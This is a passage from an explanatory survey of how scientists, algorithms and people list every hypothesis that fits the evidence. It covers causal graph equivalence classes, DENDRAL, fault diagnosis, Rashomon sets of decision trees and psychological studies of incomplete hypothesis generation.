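As variables are added, the number of possible causal graphs grows very quickly, but the average Markov equivalence class hardly grows. Gillispie and Perlman estimated that the ratio of classes to graphs levels off at about 0.267, or roughly 3.75 graphs per class. With ten variables, 99% of classes contain 24 graphs or fewer.

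The largest class, in which every pair of variables is joined, is far bigger. It has one graph for each ordering of the variables, so *n* variables give *n*! graphs (the product of the whole numbers from 1 to *n*). Ten variables give 3,628,800.

The average class size can understate how many graphs fit the data, because larger classes contain more of the graphs. On three variables, the average class has 2.27 members, but a graph picked at random belongs to a class with 3.16 members on average. The second figure is the relevant one for an investigator who thinks every graph is equally likely to be the true one. Schmid and Sly (2022), in *On the Number and Size of Markov Equivalence Classes*, proved that this second average stays below a fixed constant for any number of variables. They also proved that the ratio of classes to graphs converges to a positive value as the number of variables grows,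 which Gillispie and Perlman could only infer from the trend.

Under these assumptions, observation usually leaves only a few candidate graphs, but rarely just one. Although more than a quarter of equivalence classes have a single member, those classes contain only about 7% of all graphs.

### Sparse graphs, hidden causes and feedback

Schmid and Sly's result depends on treating all graphs as equally likely, and most graphs have many arrows. On ten variables, the classes centre on graphs with about 25 of the 45 possible arrows. Such graphs contain many unshielded colliders, which fix the directions of most arrows. Investigators usually expect real systems to have far fewer direct influences.

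Jahn, Eberhardt and Schulman (2025), in *Lower Bounds on the Size of Markov Equivalence Classes*, showed that classes become very large on average when graphs are sparse. Their argument starts from arrows that can be reversed without leaving the class, which are exactly the arrows from V to W where V and W have the same direct causes, apart from V itself.

Reversible arrows that share a variable may not give independent choices. In the fork X ← Y → Z, either arrow can be reversed alone, but reversing both produces the collider X → Y ← Z. If reversible arrows have no variables in common, reversing one doesn't change the direct causes of the variables at the ends of the others, so they all remain reversible. With *k* such arrows there are *k* independent two-way choices, so the class has at least 2ᵏ members.

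Sparse random graphs contain many of these arrows. Jahn and colleagues looked at pairs in which one variable has no causes in the graph and is the only direct cause of the other. The arrow between them is always reversible, since neither variable has any other cause, and enough of these pairs don't overlap to make the class large. If the average number of arrows per variable stays fixed as the number of variables *n* grows, the class almost always has at least 2 to the power of a constant times *n*/(log *n*)² members. This lower bound grows only slightly more slowly than an exponential.

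A sparse graph doesn't always belong to a large class. *A Note on Sampling Graphical Markov Models* (Bernstein and Tetali, 2017) points out that when the connections form a tree with no colliders, choosing the starting variable fixes the direction of every arrow. A chain of 20 variables therefore belongs to a class of only 20 graphs, while 20 variables joined in ten separate pairs give a class of 2¹⁰, or 1,024.

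The theorem also guarantees little about graphs of practical size. With the constants in the proof, the guaranteed number of non-overlapping reversible arrows doesn't reach one until the graph has more than two million variables. Classes may well become large in much smaller graphs, and Jahn and colleagues call for numerical studies of small graphs to find out.

They also dropped the other two standard assumptions, this time treating all graphs of each kind as equally likely:

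- Hidden common causes can conceal whether an arrow exists at all. Suppose A → B → C, and something unobserved influences both B and C. Without the hidden cause, an investigator could check for a direct arrow from A to C by seeing whether A and C become independent once B is known. But B is now a collider between A and the hidden cause, so knowing B creates a dependence between A and C whether or not the direct arrow exists. The expected class size is at least 2 to the power of a constant times *n*².
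- Feedback loops can run in either direction. Reversing a loop of three or more variables, and moving each arrow that enters it back by one variable, leaves every independence unchanged. With *k* loops that share no variables, the class has at least 2ᵏ members, and the expected size grows exponentially with *n*.

The first of these results assumes that any two variables have a 50% chance of sharing a hidden cause. Most real systems probably have fewer hidden causes than that, but the example with A, B and C needs only one, so even a few would leave some arrows undetermined.

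### Counting a class without listing it

A class of *n*! graphs soon becomes too large to list, but a computer can still find its exact size. *Polynomial-Time Algorithms for Counting and Sampling Markov Equivalent DAGs with Applications* (Wienöbst, Bannach and Liśkiewicz, 2023) gave the first method that does this in polynomial time, roughly *n*⁴ for *n* variables. Earlier methods took exponential time in the worst case.

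The method starts from the essential graph and deletes the arrows whose directions are settled, which leaves separate pieces made of plain lines. The directions chosen in one piece don't affect the choices in another, so the size of the class is the product of the counts for the pieces. In one example, a piece with three variables in a row has three permitted orientations and a piece with a single line has two, so the class has 3 × 2 = 6 members.

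The hard part is counting the orientations of a large piece. Each orientation has exactly one variable with no incoming arrow from within the piece. Earlier algorithms tried each variable in that role, then repeated the process on the lines whose direction was still undecided. Wienöbst and colleagues instead put a whole *clique* first, which is a group of variables all joined to one another. Every line from the clique to the rest of the piece then points outwards, whatever the order inside the clique. A clique of *k* variables therefore contributes a factor of *k*!, and the algorithm works out the rest only once.

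The same graph can arise from two different starting cliques, so the algorithm has to correct for double counting. Suppose there are four variables, with every pair joined except 1 and 4. The largest cliques are {1, 2, 3} and {2, 3, 4}. The variables in each starting clique can be ordered in 3! = 6 ways, which gives 12 orders in total. But when 2 and 3 come first, in either order, the graph is the same whether 1 or 4 comes next. The total therefore counts two graphs twice, and the class has 10 members.

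The speedup is large. Maathuis and colleagues earlier tried to estimate causal effects by going through the graphs in a class, and with 14 variables at least one of their ten runs was still unfinished after 48 hours. Wienöbst and colleagues did the counting step for a real dataset with 4,088 variables in an average of 0.07 seconds. That dataset was an easy case because its undirected pieces were small, but their guarantee also covers hard cases.

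Extra knowledge can make counting harder. If an expert supplies the directions of some arrows, fewer graphs fit, but Wienöbst and colleagues proved that counting them is intractable in general under standard assumptions about computation.

### Perturbing every variable

An experimenter can also perturb a variable and see which others respond, for instance by suppressing a gene and measuring the activity of other genes. In the ideal case, a variable responds exactly when a path of arrows leads to it from the perturbed one. Chen and colleagues use this idealised data for the causal task in HypoSpace.

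If the experimenter perturbs every variable in turn, the responses show every cause–effect pair but not which pairs have a direct arrow. Suppose A affects C. If no other variable lies between them, the graph must contain the arrow A → C, because the effect has no other route. If A affects B and B affects C, the effect already has a route, and adding or removing a direct arrow from A to C changes no response. Each of these indirect pairs is therefore a free two-way choice:

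number of graphs that fit = 2ᵐ, where *m* is the number of indirect cause–effect pairs

Schmid and Sly state an equivalent formula, which they credit to Bernstein and Tetali.

Take four variables. Perturbing A changes B, C and D; perturbing B changes C and D; perturbing C changes only D; and perturbing D changes nothing else. The arrows A → B, B → C and C → D must all be present. The indirect pairs are A and C, A and D, and B and D, so the formula gives 2³ = 8 graphs. They are the chain A → B → C → D with one of the following additions:

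- no further arrows
- A → C
- A → D
- B → D
- A → C and A → D
- A → C and B → D
- A → D and B → D
- A → C, A → D and B → D

Starting with all 543 graphs on four variables and eliminating those that don't fit the data gives the same answer. Only 79 graphs fit the response to perturbing A. Of these, 20 also fit the response to perturbing B, and 8 of those fit the response to perturbing C. All 8 fit the response to perturbing D. The order of the perturbations affects how fast the number falls, since perturbing D first would have left 200 graphs.

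According to Schmid and Sly, more graphs fit a chain of responses like this one than fit any other pattern on the same number of variables. For *n* variables, the number of graphs that fit the chain is 2 to the power (*n* − 1)(*n* − 2)/2, which is 64 for five variables and about 69 billion for ten. The largest Markov equivalence class on ten variables has only 3,628,800 graphs. If A instead affects B, C and D, and none of these affects another, there are no indirect pairs, so only one graph fits.

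Responses to experiments of this kind show which variables influence which, but not whether the influence is direct. Independencies in observational data show which variables are directly joined, but often not the direction. Together they leave only one of the eight graphs above, because each graph joins a different set of variable pairs and so no two belong to the same Markov equivalence class. In *Causal Discovery from Changes*, Tian and Pearl (2001) proved more generally that combining the two kinds of data determines the direct causes of every variable that has been perturbed.

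This also explains why *n* − 1 experiments, each randomising one variable, are enough to identify a graph on *n* variables in *On the Number of Experiments Sufficient and in the Worst Case Necessary* (Eberhardt, Glymour and Scheines, 2005). Four variables need only three experiments, whereas four rounds of responses left eight graphs possible, because each experiment uses all the statistical relationships and not just a list of which variables responded. Randomising several variables at once reduces the number further, to log₂(*n*) + 1, which is 5 experiments instead of 15 for 16 variables.

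An investigator who has only the responses might choose the graph with the fewest arrows, which in the example is the plain chain. This rule gives the wrong graph if one of the other seven is correct. *Perturbation graphs, invariant prediction and causal relations in psychology* (2021) examines a statistical version of the rule and finds no general guarantee that it recovers the true graph.

Real data also don't always show the responses the formula requires. If A raises D by one route and lowers it by another, the effects may cancel and D may seem not to respond. Tian and Pearl assume this never happens. In their simulations, the statistical test often missed real responses when the change was small.

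When two variables affect each other, no graph without loops fits the data, so the admissible set is empty until the investigator allows loops. *Causal Preference Elicitation* (2026) allows for such feedback between genes. It uses measurements of 50 genes in human leukaemia cells, taken after researchers perturbed single genes with the gene-editing tool CRISPR, and records which genes respond to which.

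## How algorithms list every explanation

A computer can list every explanation by generating the whole hypothesis space and testing each member against the evidence. This worked for the 543 causal graphs on four variables, but testing every graph on ten variables would take more than a century at a billion graphs per second. Practical algorithms therefore skip most of the space. An algorithm's list is complete only if the algorithm can reach every hypothesis and skips none that fit the evidence.

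### Building molecules from a formula

A chemical formula gives the number of atoms of each kind in a molecule but not how they connect. The DENDRAL project, which began at Stanford in 1965, developed programs to list the possible structures. In *DENDRAL*, Lindsay, Buchanan and colleagues (1993) trace the project partly to the geneticist Joshua Lederberg's work for NASA. He wanted to identify compounds on Mars with a mass spectrometer, an instrument that breaks molecules into fragments and sorts them by mass.

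Take the formula C₄H₁₀O. Carbon forms four bonds, oxygen two and hydrogen one. Four carbons and an oxygen can hold at most ten hydrogens, and only if the molecule has no rings or double bonds. That leaves two places for the oxygen:

- At the edge of the molecule, bonded to one carbon and one hydrogen. Chemists call this oxygen–hydrogen pair a hydroxyl group. The carbons form either a straight chain or a branched skeleton, and each has two distinct positions for the group, which makes four structures.
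- Between two carbons. The oxygen then splits the carbons into two and two, or into one and three. A group of three can attach by its end or its middle, so there are three structures.

The formula therefore allows seven structures, and evidence of a hydroxyl group leaves four.

If a program numbered the carbons and connected the atoms in every permissible way without removing duplicates, it would list 112 structures instead of seven. This is because renumbering the carbons makes one molecule look like several. Dividing by a constant would not correct the total, since some of the seven molecules would appear 24 times and one only four times.

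Lederberg's solution was a notation that gives each structure exactly one name. For molecules without rings, the name starts at the centre, where no branch contains more than half of the non-hydrogen atoms, and lists the branches in a fixed order. This is a *canonical form*, a standard version that replaces all the different ways of writing the same hypothesis. A program that builds only canonical forms produces each molecule once, without having to compare it with earlier ones.

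Rings made this much harder because many of them are symmetrical. The project eventually had a proof that its algorithm for rings generates every structure exactly once. The proof didn't guarantee that the program carried out the algorithm correctly, so the team also checked the program's totals against independent calculations. Lindsay and colleagues concede that nobody could prove the program correct, though they did not seriously doubt that it was.

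The chemist can use some evidence before generation starts. For example, if the chemist treats the hydroxyl group as a single unit with one free bond, the program never builds the three structures without a hydroxyl group. In a demonstration with the formula C₁₂H₁₄O, the chemist supplied nine further constraints, such as a five-membered ring containing a carbon double-bonded to oxygen. The program arranged the larger units in 18 ways, and filling in their internal structure produced 47 complete molecules. One constraint, that the molecule had no rings of three or four atoms, was an assumption, and if it was wrong, the correct structure was missing from the list.

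Other evidence helps only after a structure is complete. Another DENDRAL program predicted how each finished candidate would break up in the mass spectrometer and rejected those whose predicted spectrum did not match the measured one.

The early programs also ignored three-dimensional shape. One of the seven C₄H₁₀O molecules, butan-2-ol, exists in two mirror-image forms. Counting these separately gives eight structures, five of them with a hydroxyl group.

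### Diagnosing faults from conflicts

A machine with *n* parts allows 2ⁿ hypotheses about which parts are faulty. *A Theory of Diagnosis from First Principles* (Reiter, 1987) and *Diagnosing Multiple Faults* (de Kleer and Williams, 1987) showed how to find the hypotheses that fit the observations without testing them all. Both methods start from *conflicts*, which are sets of parts that cannot all be working, given what the machine was observed to do.

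Suppose a machine has parts A, B and C, and the observations produce the conflicts {A, B} and {B, C}. At least one part in each conflict must be faulty. Reiter proved that the smallest sufficient diagnoses are the *minimal hitting sets*, which contain at least one member of every conflict and would miss a conflict if any member were removed. His method finds them by branching:

1. The conflict {A, B} means that A or B is faulty, so the search tries each.
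2. B also belongs to {B, C}, so {B} is a diagnosis.
3. A does not belong to {B, C}, so the search adds B or C, which gives {A, B} and {A, C}.
4. {A, B} contains the smaller diagnosis {B}, so the search drops it and keeps {A, C}.

The minimal diagnoses are {B} and {A, C}. Adding another faulty part to a diagnosis keeps it consistent, so {A, B}, {B, C}, and {A, B, C} also fit. The two minimal diagnoses therefore represent all five members of the admissible set.

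This shorthand depends on assuming nothing about how a faulty part behaves. If an engineer knows that a broken valve always leaks, and the floor is dry, then the valve works and any diagnosis that lists it as broken is wrong. The minimal diagnoses may then no longer represent the whole admissible set.

De Kleer and Williams illustrate the savings with a circuit of three multipliers, M1, M2 and M3, and two adders, A1 and A2. With the inputs they chose, each multiplier should output 6. A1 adds the outputs of M1 and M2, and A2 adds those of M2 and M3, so both adders should output 12. A2 does, but A1 outputs 10.

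The wrong output shows that A1, M1 and M2 cannot all be working. The correct output from A2 yields a second conflict. If A2 and M3 work, M2 must have output 6. If M1 and A1 also work, A1 should give 12, but it does not. So A1, A2, M1 and M3 cannot all be working either.

Five parts allow 32 combinations of faults, and 27 of them fit these observations. Four minimal diagnoses represent all 27: A1 alone, M1 alone, A2 and M2 together, and M2 and M3 together. The last is easy to overlook because its two errors must cancel. For example, if M2 gives 4 and M3 gives 8, A1 outputs 10 and A2 still outputs 12.

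Reiter's method uses a theorem prover, a program that derives the consequences of logical statements, to look for a conflict that includes none of the currently suspected parts. If there is none, those parts form a diagnosis. The list of diagnoses is therefore complete only if the theorem prover never misses a conflict. This is possible for circuits, but in first-order logic, the language Reiter used to describe machines, no program can always tell whether a set of statements is consistent. Reiter put "algorithm" in quotation marks for this reason.

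*A Correction to the Algorithm in Reiter's Theory of Diagnosis* (Greiner, Smith and Wilkerson, 1989) showed that the shortcuts in Reiter's published method could lose correct diagnoses. In its example, the conflicts are {a, b}, {b, c}, {a, c}, {b, d} and {b}, so the minimal diagnoses are {a, b} and {b, c}. The search reaches {a, b} by two paths, choosing a then b, and b then a. One shortcut closes the second path because the first already covers it. When the search later finds the conflict {b}, another shortcut deletes every path that began with a, including the first path to {a, b}. The second path is already closed, so {a, b} is missing from the final list.

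Each shortcut looks reasonable, and the error arises only when they interact. In the corrected version, the two paths meet at a single node, which is kept as long as either path is. Greiner and colleagues proved that this version finds every minimal diagnosis.

Engineers often don't need the full list. According to *DynamicHS* (2020), a later version of Reiter's method, programs that choose the next measurement usually work from a sample of "leading" diagnoses, such as the most probable ones or those with the fewest faulty parts.

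### Searching until no solution remains

General-purpose logic solvers can produce complete lists without a method designed for the particular problem. The user describes each hypothesis with true-or-false variables and writes the evidence as conditions on them. The solver then either finds values that satisfy every condition or proves that there are none. To list all the solutions, the user repeats the search:

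1. Ask the solver for a solution.
2. Record it and add a condition that forbids it.
3. Ask again, and stop when the solver proves that no solution remains.

Forbidding one solution does not remove any other, and the solver cannot return a forbidden solution. The final proof shows that the list is complete.

For the machine with parts A, B and C, the conditions are "A or B is faulty" and "B or C is faulty". The solver would return five solutions and then prove that there are no others. To get only the minimal diagnoses, the user can ask for solutions with the fewest faults first and forbid every set that contains a diagnosis already found. After the solver finds {B}, it must treat B as working, so A and C must both be faulty. Once the user forbids that combination too, no solutions remain.

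Duplicates can still appear if the description includes variables that are not part of the hypothesis. If it also recorded which part failed first, the diagnosis {A, C} would appear twice, once for each order, unless the user forbade the diagnosis itself and not just one version of it. A mistake in the description, whether a person or a language model wrote it, is a more serious risk because the solver may then produce a complete list of answers to the wrong problem.

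Guziolowski, Videla and colleagues (2013), in *Exhaustively characterizing feasible logic models of a signaling network*, used a solver to study how liver cancer cells pass on chemical signals. Their data recorded the activity of 15 proteins under 64 combinations of stimulants and inhibitors. Existing knowledge of the network suggested 130 possible links, some with several inputs. Each could be present or absent, giving 2¹³⁰, or about 10³⁹, combinations of links.

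They used *answer set programming*, in which the user defines what counts as a solution and a solver searches for solutions. Their solver has a built-in mode for listing them all, so they did not need to forbid solutions by hand. The solver first minimised the error, measured as the average squared difference between prediction and data. Among the models with the lowest error, it then minimised size, measured as the total number of inputs to the links.

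The solver took about a third of a second to find that 16 models tied for best. They differed at four places in the network, each with two interchangeable arrangements, which gives 2⁴ = 16 combinations. All 16 made the same predictions for every combination of stimulants and inhibitors that the experiment allowed, so telling them apart would require perturbing or measuring other proteins.

### Listing models when the data are noisy

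Measurements contain errors, so an investigator has to decide how much error to tolerate, as with the shopper who remembered spending "about $10". Accepting only the best-fitting models could exclude the true one.

In the signalling study, allowing models up to 2% more error than the best ones raised the number from 16 to 192. A tolerance of 6% gave 6,048 models, and 10% gave 11,700. Guziolowski and colleagues used 10% as a cautious estimate of the experimental error. They also excluded models larger than the best 16; allowing two more inputs would have added hundreds of thousands of models. The list of 11,700 contains every model that meets these limits and uses only the 130 links they considered, so it leaves out any model with a link that nobody had proposed.

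With the complete list, they could measure how much an ordinary search misses. The standard tool for this problem used a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly modifies and recombines promising models. They ran it 1,000 times, at an average of about 1,000 seconds per run. Together, the runs found all 16 of the best models but only 4,706 (40%) of the 11,700 on the list, and four-fifths of the runs found no model within the tolerance. The solver produced the whole list in 70 seconds.

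Many of the 11,700 models differ in their wiring but make the same predictions, so the full set has only 91 distinct behaviours. The genetic algorithm found 51 of these, or 56%. The share it recovered therefore depends on whether each wiring or each behaviour counts as a separate hypothesis. Videla, Konokotina and colleagues later kept one representative model for each behaviour in *Designing Experiments to Discriminate Families of Logic Models* (2015). This is sensible for predicting experiments, but a biologist who wants to know which links exist still needs the separate wirings.

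Fourteen links appear in every one of the 11,700 models and 59 appear in none, so the data determine those 73, given the study's assumptions. The other 57 appear in only some of the models. The 16 best-fitting models shared a behaviour found in no other model on the list, while the most common behaviour appeared in 3,126 models. An investigator who kept only the best-fitting models would not have noticed that their behaviour was unusual.

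Machine-learning researchers call the set of near-best models a *Rashomon set*. The name goes back to the statistician Leo Breiman, who borrowed it from Akira Kurosawa's film *Rashomon*, in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same events. Much of the work on listing every model in such a set concerns *decision trees*, which classify a case by asking a series of yes-or-no questions. A tree can predict an outcome well without describing what causes it, so the trees on these lists may not be rival causal explanations.

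Xin, Zhong and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring the Whole Rashomon Set of Sparse Decision Trees*, score a tree by its error rate plus a small penalty λ for each leaf, a leaf being an end point where the tree gives its answer. A lower score is better. A tree *t* belongs to the Rashomon set if

score(*t*) ≤ (1 + ε) × best score

where ε is the tolerance. Suppose there are 1,000 cases, the penalty is 0.01 per leaf, and the best tree has five leaves and makes 100 errors. Its score is 0.10 + 0.05 = 0.15. With a tolerance of 10%, the limit is 0.165, so a tree with six leaves qualifies if it makes no more than 105 errors.

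With 20 possible questions and at most four used on each case, there are about 8 × 10¹⁸ possible trees. The algorithm avoids building most of them by calculating the best score that a partly built tree could still reach. Suppose a partly built tree has four leaves, and the ones that will not change make 130 errors in total. Its score can't fall below 0.13 + 0.04 = 0.17, even if the rest of the tree classifies every case correctly. That is over the limit, so the algorithm can discard every tree that extends this one without losing a member of the set.

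Xin and colleagues gave the first complete list for this kind of tree. On one standard test problem, their program found about 100 million qualifying trees in 46 seconds. In the same time, a method that samples trees at random according to their probability found 488 different trees. Methods that repeatedly fit trees to parts of the data found about 20,000. Most of the trees from these other methods did not qualify. Xin and colleagues remark that without the full list, they would not have known how little sampling finds.

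Some later programs do not require a complete list. *SORTeD Rashomon Sets of Sparse Decision Trees* (2025) describes one that lists trees from best to worst, so if the user stops it early, the list still contains every tree that scores better than the last one.

*From Rashomon Theory to PRAXIS* (Heile, McTavish and colleagues, 2026) presents PRAXIS, a program that runs faster than exact programs but isn't guaranteed to find every tree. Before exploring a question, PRAXIS quickly builds one good tree that starts with it, and drops the question if that tree scores over the limit. A better tree starting with the same question might have qualified, so PRAXIS can miss some trees, but every tree it returns does qualify. On 22 datasets for which an exact program could supply the full list, PRAXIS found more than 98% of the trees on average. On data about customers leaving a company, it took 35 seconds,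 while the exact program took about 34 hours. On the largest dataset, with 11 million cases, none of the exact programs finished within 90 hours and 200 gigabytes of memory, so nobody knows what share of the trees PRAXIS found.

These lists were also complete only for questions chosen in advance. A number such as age had to become a yes-or-no question, such as whether someone is under 40, which excluded trees that divide people at 37 from the hypothesis space. *ArborEnum* (Heile, McTavish and colleagues, 2026) considers every cut-off that the data can distinguish. Suppose scores now count errors instead of error rates, the limit is 75, and the best tree that divides people at a certain age scores 85. Moving the cut-off so that eight people change sides can lower the score to 77 at best, so the program can skip the new cut-off. If 12 people would change sides, the score could fall to 73, so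 the program has to check. The paper's experiments showed that using only a few cut-offs can miss many good trees and even some important variables.

### When the list is too long or infinite

Some complete lists are too long to be useful. For data on criminal reoffending, Xin and colleagues found a Rashomon set of about 10¹² trees. Their program can save space by storing each shared branch only once, and can then draw trees from the set at random.

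Even without printing every answer, it can be hard to tell whether a list is complete. Bylander, Allemang and colleagues (1991), in *The Computational Complexity of Abduction*, studied problems in which an explanation is a set of causes that accounts for all the observations and contains no unnecessary cause. They found that the difficulty depends on how causes interact:

- If each cause produces its effects independently of the others, a computer can find one explanation quickly. Counting all the explanations is #P-complete, which means that a fast method for it would also solve a large class of counting problems widely believed to have none.
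- If causes can also produce an effect together that none produces alone, deciding whether a given list has left out an explanation is NP-complete. Computer scientists widely believe that no method solves such problems quickly in every case.
- If some causes rule each other out, deciding whether there is even one explanation is NP-complete.

Eiter and Gottlob (1995) proved in *The Complexity of Logic-Based Abduction* that the problem is probably even harder when the background knowledge can be any set of statements in propositional logic, which combines simple statements with words such as "and", "or" and "not". Just checking that a proposed explanation implies the observations can then be hard. If the knowledge consists only of simple if-then rules, this check is easy, but deciding whether an explanation exists is still NP-complete in general.

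These results describe the worst cases. Guziolowski and colleagues' solver handled 10³⁹ combinations in just over a minute because the evidence and the limits on size let it rule out most of them in groups. But the theorems mean that no one should expect a single method to work that well on every problem.

An infinite set can't be listed at all, but sometimes a formula can describe every member. Biologists use evolutionary trees of living species to estimate how often lineages split into new species and how often they died out. Louca and Pennell (2020), in *Extant Timetrees Are Consistent with a Myriad of Diversification Histories*, proved that infinitely many histories of these two rates give any such tree exactly the same probability. Write λ for the rate of splitting, μ for the rate of extinction, and *t* for time before the present. If the tree includes all the living species in the group,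 two histories are indistinguishable whenever they have the same present value of λ and the same value at every time of

λ − μ + (1/λ) × dλ/d*t*

where dλ/d*t* is the rate at which λ changes as one looks further back. Suppose that λ was always 0.2 and μ always 0.1 per lineage per million years. The expression then equals 0.1 throughout. Now suppose instead that no species ever went extinct. Setting μ to zero and solving for λ gives a rate of splitting that was close to 0.1 in the distant past and rose to 0.2 today. One history has constant rates and many extinctions, while the other has a rising rate and none, yet both fit every possible tree of living species equally well.

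A biologist can generate further members of the family by choosing another extinction history and solving for λ again, and can use the same expression to check whether a proposed history belongs to the family. Fossils of extinct species could rule out the history without extinctions, but a larger tree of living species could not.

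## How completely people generate hypotheses

A logic solver can keep searching until it proves that no explanation remains, but a mechanic or physician usually has to decide without such proof when to stop looking for possible causes. Psychologists have measured how many hypotheses people produce before they stop, and how complete people think their lists are.

Much of the evidence comes from a three-year research programme at the University of Oklahoma. *Hypothesis Generation* (Gettys, Manning and colleagues, 1980) summarises the programme's experiments. It concludes that people miss many of the hypotheses they should consider and believe their lists are much more complete than they are.

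### Measuring what people miss

To calculate what share of the hypotheses someone has found, an experimenter needs a reference list. In an early Oklahoma experiment, the researchers chose the three hypotheses they considered most plausible for each problem. Only 19.9% of the participants thought of all three, half thought of at least two, and 92% thought of at least one. These figures depend on the researchers' opinion of what was plausible, so the team later used more objective lists.

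One solution was to pool the participants' answers, as Mehle did in *Hypothesis generation in an automobile malfunction inference task*, a doctoral dissertation from the same programme. The participants were expert mechanics from the university's motor pool and undergraduates who said they knew something about cars. Each read a description of a malfunctioning car and thought aloud about what might be wrong with it.

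The mechanics produced an average of 3.36 hypotheses per problem, and the undergraduates 3.43. Mehle combined everyone's lists and removed the causes that did not fit the description, leaving an average of 17.8 per problem. A mathematical model that allowed for causes nobody had mentioned gave an estimated total of 21.5. The average participant therefore recovered about 19% of the causes on the pooled list, or about 16% of the estimated total. Participants gave only about one ill-fitting cause for every ten problems, so their validity was about 97%.

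A pooled list also gives every cause equal weight. Mehle could not tell which causes were plausible, so a participant who missed 14 causes may have missed mostly far-fetched ones.

Another set of experiments avoided this problem by using university records. Participants learned which courses a student had taken and listed the subjects the student might be majoring in. The researchers used 166,858 enrolment records to calculate how probable each major was, given the courses. Adding up the probabilities of the majors on a participant's list gives the probability that the list contains the right one. If 40% of the students who took a course were majoring in biology and 25% in chemistry, a list with just those two majors would score 0.65.

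Participants were told to ignore any major with a probability below 2%. Someone who listed all the others would have scored 0.889 on the average problem. In one experiment, third- and fourth-year students scored 0.477, and professional course advisers scored 0.506. Both groups' lists would therefore have omitted the true major about half the time, compared with 11% for a complete list, so they were leaving out plausible majors as well as far-fetched ones.

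The advisers had a small but statistically reliable lead, and the mechanics had none. Gettys and colleagues caution against concluding that expertise is unimportant, because they deliberately chose tasks that students could also do, which excluded problems only a specialist could understand.

In another task, participants saw a simplified census map with an unknown area marked on it and suggested what the area might be. The average participant gave about three good answers, out of at least 26. Performance varied between people, but it was only weakly related to general intelligence. A test that asks for unusual uses of household objects, such as using a coat hanger to toast marshmallows, predicted performance better. The correlation was 0.51, which accounts for about a quarter of the variation between people. But even participants who scored well on both skills that the researchers thought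 the test involved averaged only 3.6 good answers.

Groups did slightly better than individuals. In a version of the majors task, people working alone scored 0.335 and groups of four scored 0.427. Pooling the lists of four people who had worked alone gave 0.540, so the groups seem to have lost more than half of their potential gain through discussion. If one person's success had been unrelated to another's, four such lists would together have contained the true major about 80% of the time. The lower actual score suggests that people tended to think of the same majors.

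### How complete people think their lists are

Participants in some of the majors experiments also estimated the probability that the true major was on a given list rather than among "all other" majors. The overwhelming majority of these estimates were too high. The researchers suspected that people judged "all other" majors by the examples that came to mind, and that too few examples came to mind. They asked some participants to think of other majors before giving an estimate, and gave other participants examples. Both groups still overestimated, but by less.

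People who judged their own lists overestimated more than people who judged lists supplied by the experimenters. Gettys and colleagues suggest that people who wrote their own lists had used up most of their ideas, so they had few left for imagining what was missing. This seems to conflict with findings, cited in *Where do hypotheses come from?* (Dasgupta, Schulz and Gershman, 2017), that people assign a lower probability to hypotheses they generated themselves than to the same hypotheses generated by someone else. The two results may be compatible, because a person can doubt each idea on a list and still overlook what is not on it.

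Mehle could show that the participants as a group were overconfident, even without records from which to calculate the true probabilities of car faults. The probabilities of all the possible explanations for a malfunction should add up to 1. When Mehle assigned the participants' estimates to the causes on the pooled list, the total was 5.04.

Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein found a similar effect in an experiment on *fault trees*, which are branching diagrams of the ways something can fail. They first published the experiment in 1978 and described it again in *Facts vs. Fears* (1980). College students saw a fault tree for a car that would not start. It had branches for the battery, the starting system, the fuel system, the ignition system, the engine and mischief, and a seventh for "all other problems". The students estimated how many of every 100 starting failures belonged in each category.

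Other students saw a tree with three of the named branches missing. The instructions said that the categories probably did not cover everything. The omitted problems still cause failures, so their share should have moved to "all other problems", but most of it did not. The researchers also repeated the experiment with professional mechanics.

| Participants | Missing branches | "All other" with the full tree | What it should have been | What it was | Share of the missing probability that moved |
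|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | Starting, ignition, mischief | 7.8% | 46.8% | 14.0% | 16% |
| Students | Battery, fuel, engine | 7.8% | 61.1% | 22.7% | 28% |
| Mechanics | Starting, ignition, mischief | 6.0% | 44.1% | 21.5% | 41% |

The rest of the probability went to the branches still on the diagram. For example, students who saw the first shortened tree blamed the battery for 43% of failures, compared with 26% among those who saw the full tree.

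Slovic and colleagues say the mechanics, who averaged about 15 years of experience, were almost as insensitive to the missing branches as the students. That seems too harsh, because with the same branches missing, the mechanics moved 41% of the probability and the students only 16%. But the comparison is uncertain, since only 13 mechanics saw the full tree and 16 saw the shortened one.

### Other explanations of the fault-tree result

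The obvious explanation is that people forgot about causes the diagram didn't show. Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested this against two alternatives. The first is that people were unsure what belonged in each category. A student who sees no branch for the starting system might remember the starter motor but count a faulty one as an engine problem, which would raise the engine's share. The second is that people trusted the diagram. They may assume it includes everything important, and it would then be sensible to assign a small share to "all other", even though the diagram is misleading.

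Russo and Kolzow varied the credibility of the story that accompanied the tree, and separately recorded which causes people thought of and how people categorized them. They found that forgetting was a widespread problem and that ambiguity sometimes added to it, but they could not trace any of the effect to credibility.

*Subjective probability assessment in decision analysis* (2005) proposes that people start by giving every listed category the same probability and then adjust too little. Each category would start at 14% in a list of seven and 25% in a list of four, so removing categories would raise the probability given to "all other problems" even if nobody thought about what was missing. Five experiments supported this, and the bias was weaker among people who knew more about the subject, which fits the mechanics' better performance.

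People who saw a shortened tree probably also forgot some of the missing causes, because equal starting points can't fully explain their estimates. In all three rows of the table, they gave "all other problems" less than 25%, but starting at 25% and adjusting towards 47% or 61% would have produced more than 25%.

### Settling on one rule too soon

People may also stop looking for alternatives once they have one hypothesis that seems to work. The psychologist Peter Wason published the best-known demonstration in 1960, and *Selective hypothesis testing* (Sanbonmatsu, Posavac and colleagues, 1998) discusses it. Wason gave participants the numbers 2, 4, 6 and said that they followed a rule. To discover the rule, participants proposed other sets of three numbers and learned whether each set fitted.

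The rule was any three increasing numbers. Many participants quickly guessed a narrower rule, such as consecutive even numbers, and tested it with sets like 8, 10, 12. Each "yes" made them more confident. But 8, 10, 12 fits both rules, so the answer removed neither from the admissible set. Testing 1, 2, 3 would have distinguished the two rules, because it fits only the correct one.

Joshua Klayman and Young-Won Ha argued in 1987 that *positive testing*, their term for testing cases that a hypothesis says will succeed, is often sensible, so people need not always look for cases that it says will fail. Suppose there are 1,000 possible cases and the true rule covers ten of them. Someone's guess also covers ten cases, but only five of those fit the true rule. A positive test will expose the mistake half the time. Testing one of the 990 cases that the guess excludes will expose it only about one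 time in 200, because only five of those cases fit the true rule.

Positive testing fails in Wason's task because any set of numbers that fits the usual guess (consecutive even numbers in ascending order) also fits the true rule (increasing numbers), so a positive test can never produce a "no". If the rule were consecutive even numbers in ascending order and the guess were increasing numbers, 1, 2, 3 would be a positive test and would refute the guess.

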